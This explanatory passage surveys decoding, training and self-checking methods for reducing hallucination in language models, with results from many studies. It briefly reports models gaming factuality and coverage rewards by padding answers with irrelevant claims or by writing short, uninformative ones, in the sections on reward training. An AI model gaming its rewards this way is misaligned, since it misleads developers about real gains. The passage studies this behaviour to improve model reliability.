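Suppose a model has written "The Forth Bridge opened in" and is choosing among three years. This example uses invented logits and, for simplicity, counts each year as one token.

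| Year | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 3.0 | 93.6% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| 1894 | 1.5 | 4.7% | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| 1889 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Many systems also use nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then draws at random from that group. At T = 1 and p = 0.8, the group contains 1890 and 1894. At p = 0.7, it contains only 1890.

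The model in this example gives the right year the highest probability, but at T = 1 without nucleus sampling it still writes a wrong one 26% of the time. Even if a model gives the right detail a 95% probability at each of ten points in a biography, random choice has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. Randomness does little harm when the options are "big" and "large", but it can cause an error in a date because only one value is right.

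Greedy decoding removes these errors, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. If the model gives every possible birthday the same probability, the greedy choice is as likely to be wrong as a random one. The model will also give the same wrong date every time, which may reassure a user who asks twice.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared the two approaches by having models continue a given sentence and counting the share of names and other specific entities that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For their largest model, greedy decoding reduced this share from 33.3% to 20.9%. In some of the remaining errors, the model confused similar entities. For example, it credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes books similar to those of the real author, Nicholas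 Sparks. Greedy decoding also made the text much more repetitive.

### Temperature and invented answers about documents

People who want factual answers often set the temperature to zero. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this practice on 35 open models, using 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so every question had a known answer and could be scored without a judge model.

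Most questions were about a fact from one document or a result that combined several, such as a total. The rest were trap questions, about either entities that appeared nowhere in the documents or details that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model got wrong, typically by inventing an answer.

Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). Roig tested all 35 models with about 32,000 tokens of text (roughly 25,000 words), and also tested 26 of them at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000. The table gives the fabrication rate for some of the models at whichever temperature produced the least fabrication.

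| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

The median model fabricated about 25% of its answers to trap questions at the shortest input length. Seven of the 35 models tested at that length fabricated less than 10%, compared with five of 26 at the middle length and none of 11 at the longest. The last result is partly because some models couldn't take that much text, including GLM 4.5, which did best at the two shorter lengths.

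Temperature mattered much less. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for the majority of models. This overstates the result, because it compares zero with the best of three higher temperatures. If the four settings differed only by chance, one of the three higher ones would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 75% of combinations, but one of them did in only 53%.

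The direction of the effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7% at a temperature of zero to 9.8% at 1.0, while other models fabricated least at a higher temperature. Changing the temperature rarely moved a model's overall accuracy by more than three percentage points, whereas the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

There is stronger evidence that a temperature of zero makes endless repetition more likely. When Llama 3.1 8B was given 128,000 tokens of documents, 14.1% of its responses at a temperature of zero ran until they hit the output limit, compared with 2.1% at 1.0. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so once repeating a phrase becomes the most probable continuation, it keeps repeating it.

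A model could be good at finding facts and still often invent them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama made up answers to about half of the trap questions, while GLM did so for only 3%. If an invented answer is a model's most probable response when the documents lack the information, a lower temperature makes that answer more likely. The study covered only English documents and open models available by the end of 2025, so its rates don't describe the leading commercial systems.

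### Narrowing the choice as a sentence proceeds

Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. They reasoned that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are acceptable, than near the end, where the earlier words leave few true options. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to very little, but the next words can make the sentence false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p with each token:

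pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is a floor that keeps some variety. The value resets to p at the start of each sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value is 0.9 at the first token, 0.59 at the fifth and 0.35 at the tenth. The floor applies from the twelfth. In the Forth Bridge example at T = 1, the value falls below 0.736 at the third token, so 1890 would be the only candidate left from that point on.

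The results below are for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Higher diversity values mean that ten continuations of the same prompt are more varied.

| Method | Entities not in the Wikipedia article | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |

Factual-nucleus sampling kept most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with much less repetition, but the test scored only the first sentence after each prompt. *REAL Sampling* (2024), which introduced a rival method, extended the same test to three sentences and found a similar overall pattern. Three sentences is still far shorter than a research report, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

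### Contrasting late layers with early ones

Temperature and nucleus sampling never change which token ranks first. Contrastive methods can, because they compare two sets of predictions. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works on correcting a model's output without retraining it, and gives a general formula for many contrastive methods:

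score(w) = a × log p₊(w) − b × log p₋(w)

The system favors tokens that are more probable in the preferred prediction p₊ than in the reference prediction p₋. The weights a and b set the strength of the contrast.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", takes both predictions from the same model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally uses only the last one to predict the next token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from evidence that factual knowledge tends to affect the prediction in later layers. At each token, the method has four steps:

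1. The system computes next-token probabilities from the final layer and from a set of earlier layers.
2. It selects the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.
3. It rejects any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the leading token's.
4. It scores each remaining token x and chooses the next token from the resulting distribution.

score(x) = log q_final(x) − log q_early(x)

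Suppose a model is naming the capital of Washington state. The final layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer, Olympia, 0.4. An earlier layer gives Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.05. Seattle's score is log(0.5/0.5), or 0, while Olympia's is log(0.4/0.05), or about 2.1, so the model picks Olympia. Without step 3, an absurd token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score higher than both.

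Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. DoLa raised the models' combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points. The 33-billion-parameter model gained the most, but Huang points out that its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while its share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. DoLa cut the share of questions to which this model replied "I have no comment" from 38% to 8%. For example, the model gave a false answer about the effects of red shoes, a question it had declined to answer without DoLa. The other three models became more truthful.

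Gains were smaller, from 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points, on FACTOR, a test in which a model picks the correct continuation of a long passage from four options. Models using DoLa also tended to repeat earlier sentences, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

DoLa also needs tuning. Contrasting with later layers worked best on TruthfulQA, while earlier layers worked best on FACTOR and step-by-step reasoning. A long answer mixes short, critical facts with ordinary connecting text, so it isn't obvious which range of layers to use. DoLa also can't correct a falsehood learned in training, because a misconception may gain probability through the layers just as a fact does.

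### Contrasting predictions with and without the document

In retrieval products, the more useful comparison is between what the model predicts with the document and what it predicts from its parameters alone. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two". Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for every token and combines the logits:

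adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

Take a weight α of 0.5 and suppose that the document gives one date while the model's parameters favour another.

| Date | Logit with the document | Logit without it | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's date | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| The remembered date | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.80 |

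Ordinary greedy decoding picks the remembered date, which scores 2.2 against 2.0 for the source's date, even though the model has the document. After the adjustment, it picks the source's date, which scores 2.75 against 1.80. If these were the only options and the system sampled at a temperature of 1, the adjustment would raise the chance of picking the source's date from 45% to 72%.

The calculation is the same when the source gives a wrong date. Huang notes that the wrong date may be the token that loses the most probability when the passage is removed. The adjustment can then make an answer more faithful to its source but less accurate.

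Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which other researchers had replaced the correct answer with another name. With α = 1, the share of questions for which LLaMA-30B gave the replacement name rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On news summaries, with α = 0.5, the model's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

More recent results are less impressive. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) tested the method on six newer open models. The method raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong. By these figures, it improves the average only if more than about 21% of questions come with a contradicting passage that the model should follow.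 The newer models also had less room to improve, because they already followed altered passages much more often than LLaMA had.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example of a good passage leading to a worse answer. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage gave the correct answer, Michael Gambon. Llama or another model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. The formula can do this when the model already ranks the right answer highest without the passage. Suppose Gambon has a logit of 3.0 both with and without the passage, while Harris has 2.5 with it and 1.0 without. At α = 0.5, Gambon stays at 3.0 and Harris rises to 3.25.

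Tao and Agrawal's method chooses between the model's predictions with and without the passage at each token. If the two barely differ and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the prediction without it. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that one is confident, and a contrast between the two if it isn't. The method used the contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and in a small test the results were almost the same without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing between the two predictions.

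That decision remains difficult. On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% correctly without the passages, 29% with them and 31% with the new method. In Lee, Park and Lim's comparison, the method's average score was only about 0.2 points above ordinary sampling.

Lee, Park and Lim instead refined the contrast. The original method removes the passage, which also removes the instruction to use it, so two things change at once. The new method makes two comparisons, one with an instruction to ignore the passage and one with an unrelated passage in its place, and weights them separately. It raised scores by 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and made 3.7% of correct answers wrong, rather than 7.1%. It requires three predictions for every token.

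### Steering internal activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers, called activations, before they become token scores. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma, which made the model decline questions, was one example. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make answers more truthful in a similar way:

1. They gave LLaMA true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions and recorded the activations of each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens.
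2. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using the activations. The best reached 83.3% accuracy.
3. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting.
4. For each of these heads, they found the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
5. While the model wrote, they moved each selected head's activations in that direction at every token.

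new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the shift. The shift adds almost no computation when the model runs, because it is fixed and a developer can build it into the model.

Steering doubled the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. But on the original LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering (49.5% against 43.5%), and combining the two raised the score only to 51.4%.

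Pushing a model too strongly makes it decline more questions. On Vicuna, another LLaMA variant, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging from the published scores, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that it lost some general language ability.

Li and colleagues applied the same directions to three other tests without retuning. LLaMA's accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, a broad exam. These gains are encouraging, but in all three tests the model only had to rank answers the researchers supplied.

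### Costs and access

| Method | Extra work for each token | Access needed | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual-nucleus sampling | Almost none | Token probabilities | Repetition and less varied text |
| DoLa | 1% to 8% more time | Predictions from inner layers | Repetition, and layers that suit only some tasks |
| Context-aware decoding | A second prediction | Logits | Errors copied from the document, and correct answers overwritten |
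| Activation steering | Almost none after setup | Activations and labelled examples | More refusals and weaker language ability |

People who use commercial models can't apply most of these methods because they lack the required access. Tao and Agrawal tested GPT-5.2 with and without passages, but couldn't apply their decoding method because OpenAI doesn't expose the necessary logits. The company that runs a model can still use such methods internally.

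Tuning a method takes extra work that running times don't include. Among the methods Huang counts as needing no training, four of the 15 that change token scores and six of the 16 that change internal states require calibration data. Huang also argues that methods can't be ranked by the gains reported in different papers, because the models, tasks and measures differ. A fairer test would use the same questions with and without a method and report how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, since two methods with the same average gain can differ greatly in both numbers.

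### Long answers and reasoning models

None of the four original studies checked a long answer claim by claim. Factual-nucleus sampling was tested on single sentences, and activation steering on short answers and ranking. Context-aware decoding improved news summaries, but these are short and keep to one document. Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare longer chatbot answers, and it preferred those written with DoLa, but this doesn't show that their facts were right. Tao and Agrawal included long expert questions, but scored the answers by their similarity to a reference answer, which can miss a wrong date in an otherwise similar text.

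Chakrabarti's experiment is the best sign that changing token choices can help in long answers, but it used a stronger model's probabilities, whereas DoLa and activation steering rely only on the original model's knowledge. Huang recommends that future tests check facts later in an answer as well as the first disputed name, and measure how much information the answer retains. Otherwise, a method that makes a model omit difficult claims could look like an improvement.

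There is even less evidence on current reasoning models. The original tests of DoLa, context-aware decoding and activation steering used models from 2023 or earlier, and Lee, Park and Lim switched off the reasoning mode of the four Qwen3 models in their comparison. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, so a small change at each token has many more chances to improve the reasoning or misdirect it. Greedy decoding isn't a safe default for these models either, since Qwen3's developers advise against it.

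## Training models to make fewer unsupported claims

Unlike decoding methods, training changes a model's parameters so that it is less likely to write unsupported claims. The checking happens during development, so users don't have to wait for it. Ordinary post-training rewards answers that people like, while factuality training checks the claims inside each answer. Most factuality training methods still combine the verdicts into one score.

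### Learning from pairs of answers

For *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built their training data without human labels. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people, and FActScore's automatic checker calculated each biography's precision. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with higher precision became the preferred answer. The researchers did the same with answers to medical questions.

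They then trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this training, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. At first both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 (with β = 1).

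Llama 2's precision on people who weren't in the training data was 89.5%, compared with 70.1% for a version trained only to imitate the sampled biographies. Correct facts per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and wrong ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. On the same test, DoLa reached 69.6% precision and activation steering 76.0%. Human checkers also found that Llama 1's precision rose from 58% to 85%.

Tian and colleagues also tried ranking answers without documents. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. Precision reached 84.6%, but the biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts than before.

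Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes all the sentences in a preferred answer more likely, including any false ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects preference pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual than the rejected one.

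### Why more accurate examples can backfire

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on more accurate answers makes its own answers more accurate. The training data were biographies that Llama 2 had written with the help of retrieved documents. These had a FActScore of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% for those it wrote without documents. The table shows the model's scores after training, when it again wrote without documents.

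| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Imitate its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Imitate the retrieval-based biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO: prefer the more accurate of its own biographies | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO: prefer retrieval-based biographies to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

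Lin and colleagues think this happened because the retrieved documents supplied facts the model didn't know, so training encouraged it to state unfamiliar information. A model that learns to include an obscure judge's birthplace may start giving other judges' birthplaces, whether or not it knows them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cites several other studies that linked training on unfamiliar facts to more hallucination.

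FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers for requests that need facts and on human-written answers for the rest. It then adds DPO pairs ranked by factuality. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training, to 47.9%, and a judge model rated the answers about equally helpful.

### Rewarding answers during training

The pairs in these studies came from an earlier version of the model, so they can't correct mistakes that appear as training proceeds. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers:

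1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker compares their claims with retrieved evidence.
3. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward for each answer.
4. An update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Many studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

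Every token in an answer normally gets the same advantage, so training on a poor answer makes its true claims less likely along with its false ones. *FARCA* (2026) tries to assign credit to individual facts instead.

The reward formula matters a great deal. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, used this one:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

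Three invented answers show what different rewards encourage. The short answer has two claims, both supported. The useful answer has ten relevant claims, one of which the evidence contradicts. The padded answer adds 20 true but irrelevant claims to the useful answer.

| Reward | Short answer | Useful answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, F/T | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
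| F/(T + 1) plus detail (λ = 0.1) | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 1 if nothing is wrong, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plain precision favours short answers. Adding 1 to the denominator is enough to reverse that here, but it also rewards padding, and the detail term increases that reward. The Meta researchers saw such padding in an early run. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

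After a first round of imitation training, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 questions. They averaged the results over six sets of long factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
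| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision and the second-most supported claims was rated lowest by GPT-4o, because it had drifted towards general statements that didn't answer the question. DPO had a similar problem, with a precision of 67.8% and a win rate of only 37.8%.

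The preference term helped, but its weight of 0.1 is small. In the invented example, the useful answer would earn 0.92 if the judge preferred it, still less than the 0.94 the padded answer would earn without being preferred.

### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer scores 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer therefore can't make up for an error, as in the last row of the invented example. Luo and colleagues treat this and the continuous reward as the two representative approaches.

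The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. A continuous reward based on supported claims reduced it to 40.6%, and DPO reduced it to 53.4%. Rewarding general quality alone raised it to 65.4%, which is consistent with raters' tendency to favour detail they haven't checked.

The all-or-nothing reward also did less harm to the model's other abilities. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with this reward and to 42.2 with the continuous reward. The average over ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding barely changed. However, the researchers stopped training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, which limited how large a decline they could find. The continuous reward apparently also lacked the preference term that had helped in Meta's study.

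The model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions about obscure subjects, the model learned to decline 55% of the time. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before, so the training had not removed its knowledge of the answers.

This result depends on the KL penalty. When the penalty was too small, the model earned its reward by writing short, uninformative answers. The researchers used a weight of 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so a developer may have to tune the weight for each model.

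Because the reward penalizes only contradictions, an answer can still earn 1 with an invented detail that the documents don't mention.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Instead of counting supported claims, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question a checklist of required and optional points, which language models had written. The coverage score C depends mostly on the required points, and optional ones count only once the answer includes all the required ones. The combined reward was:

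reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × W

G is 1 only if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and W is again a judge's preference. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on questions about a supplied document, averaged over two judge models.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support only (G) | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
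| Checklist only (C) | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |
| Combined | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made answers half as long. In early runs with another model, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect. Combining the two rewards improved both measures, but 42% of answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence.

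*Eat Your Precision* (2026) also found that models game rewards for coverage, and it adds a requirement that each part of the answer be correct and necessary.

Baidu's *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds its checklists from the model's own knowledge. The original model answers each question eight times, and a checker keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports. A second, smaller model learns from the verified claims to score the truthfulness of new ones. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with only the truthfulness reward raised precision on one set of long questions from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. With both the truthfulness and checklist rewards, precision was 55.2% and recall was 68.1%.

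### Training that removes refusals

Reinforcement learning for other skills can make unsupported answers more common. Developers often train reasoning models on maths problems with right-or-wrong scoring, which does not reward a model for declining to answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affected four small models. After training on about 40,000 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of one set of unanswerable maths questions, down from 30%. In one example, the researchers removed the statement that a list of consecutive numbers began with 1, which left the problem with no single answer. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

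The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" for those. The refusal rate rose to 85% on unanswerable maths questions and from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 90% to 85%. The method worked for three of the models but barely affected the smallest, which needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. All the answerable test questions were about maths, so the study didn't test whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

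Reasoning models also do worse on long factual answers. In Meta's tests, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning. The researchers suspect the cause is training focused on maths and code, but they didn't isolate its effect.

### Errors and costs of the checker

A model trained against a checker can learn the checker's mistakes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared two people's labels for 300 claims with the verdicts of VERISCORE, the checker behind Meta's reward. Where the two people agreed with each other, VERISCORE was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would penalize many true claims, probably most often those with little evidence online.

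A checker's mistakes can also lower the reward for long answers. Suppose a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, independently of the others. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an entirely correct answer with ten claims would earn the reward 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims 36% of the time.

Checking thousands of answers also takes a lot of time and computing power. The original version of VERISCORE took about two minutes per answer. The Meta researchers reduced this to less than five seconds by running steps in parallel, but the checking alone used 32 high-end processors. Chen and colleagues saved web pages in advance and checked each answer as a whole, which made checking two to four times faster. Baidu's method needed 20 hours of preparation but doesn't search during training. It then took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. With this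 method, errors in the original model's knowledge could survive, although the Wikipedia check should catch some of them.

### Whether the gains hold up

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of five methods, including FLAME and Meta's, and did not fully succeed with any of them. They confirmed FLAME's gain in factual accuracy, with a FActScore of 54.2%, but its answers won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%.

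The researchers also applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested them in the same way. On biographies, the untrained model had a precision of 35.1%, the version trained with Meta's method 34.2% and the FLAME version 33.8%. Meta's method produced the only real gain, a small one on a score that excluded irrelevant claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained irrelevant claims. Meta's reward may therefore not have caused these claims, although it did increase with their number.

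These results don't refute Meta's findings. Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the published amount of training for that method, updated only a small set of added parameters, and trained each model once. They didn't test the all-or-nothing reward or Wang and colleagues' checklists. But the large published gains still lack independent confirmation.

Models trained with these methods can also perform poorly on tasks outside their training. On one set of short factual questions, training with Meta's method reduced the share the model declined from 81% to 41%, but raised its share of wrong answers from about 15% to 53%. A model trained with another method, FAITH, on short reference answers wrote biographies that averaged less than one claim. In Wang and colleagues' study, the reward for support alone lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined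 reward raised it to 29.2%. None of their rewards taught the Qwen model to write reliable biographies from memory. Fewer than 1% of those biographies were free of unsupported sentences, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the model's knowledge.

Companies have disclosed a good deal about this research. Meta published its reward formula, code and training data, Baidu released code and models, and Xiaomi researchers co-wrote the checklist study. All of these experiments used open models, so they don't show how any company trains its commercial assistants. A low error rate in a system card doesn't show what training produced it either. Even published methods can be hard to reconstruct. FLAME's code isn't public, and Amatya and colleagues asked the five research groups about differences between their papers and the released materials, but only one group had replied by the time Amatya's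 team wrote up its results.

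## Checking and correcting an answer before it is shown

Training makes unsupported claims rarer, and a system can also check each draft before the user sees it. This check needs a signal that identifies doubtful claims and a rule for handling them. The signal can come from inconsistencies between several answers to the same question, a comparison with documents, or the model's internal activations.

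### Asking the same question again

A model that has learned a fact should state it consistently, whereas an invented detail is likely to change from one answer to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this idea to score sentences without any outside documents:

1. The model writes the main answer, then 20 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
2. A language model compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the other answers and replies "yes" if the other answer supports the sentence or "no" if it doesn't.
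3. The sentence's score is the share of "no" replies.

A birthplace that 15 of the 20 other biographies don't support would score 0.75. In a test on 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, 73% of which contained errors, the method identified the false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did.

Comparing whole answers can make a true statement look doubtful, because one biography may leave out a birthplace that another includes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore ask about each claim separately:

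1. A language model splits the answer into claims and writes questions that each claim could answer.
2. The original model answers each question three more times.
3. The system groups these answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
4. It calculates the entropy of the groups and averages the result over the claim's questions.

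semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a draft dates the Forth Bridge to 1894 and the three new answers are 1890, 1890 and 1889. The shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.04. If all four answers are 1894, the entropy is zero and the false date passes the check.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy mainly on single-sentence answers. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a small test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, semantic entropy also did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to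 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the system put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Errors the model repeats every time

The main weakness of sampling is that a repeated wrong date scores zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared errors that stayed the same across 15 further samples with errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors, depending on the model and question set, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so sampling may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

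*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten sampled answers. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which would make these repeated errors easier to detect.

Sampling is also less effective at detecting unsupported claims that follow other unsupported claims. Chakrabarti found that, in four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run. These later claims were almost four times as numerous as the first ones.

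Answers based on retrieved documents are another difficult case. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 sets of tasks. On retrieval-based answers from four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. This may be because a model given the same passage each time can misread it the same way.

### Comparing each claim with evidence

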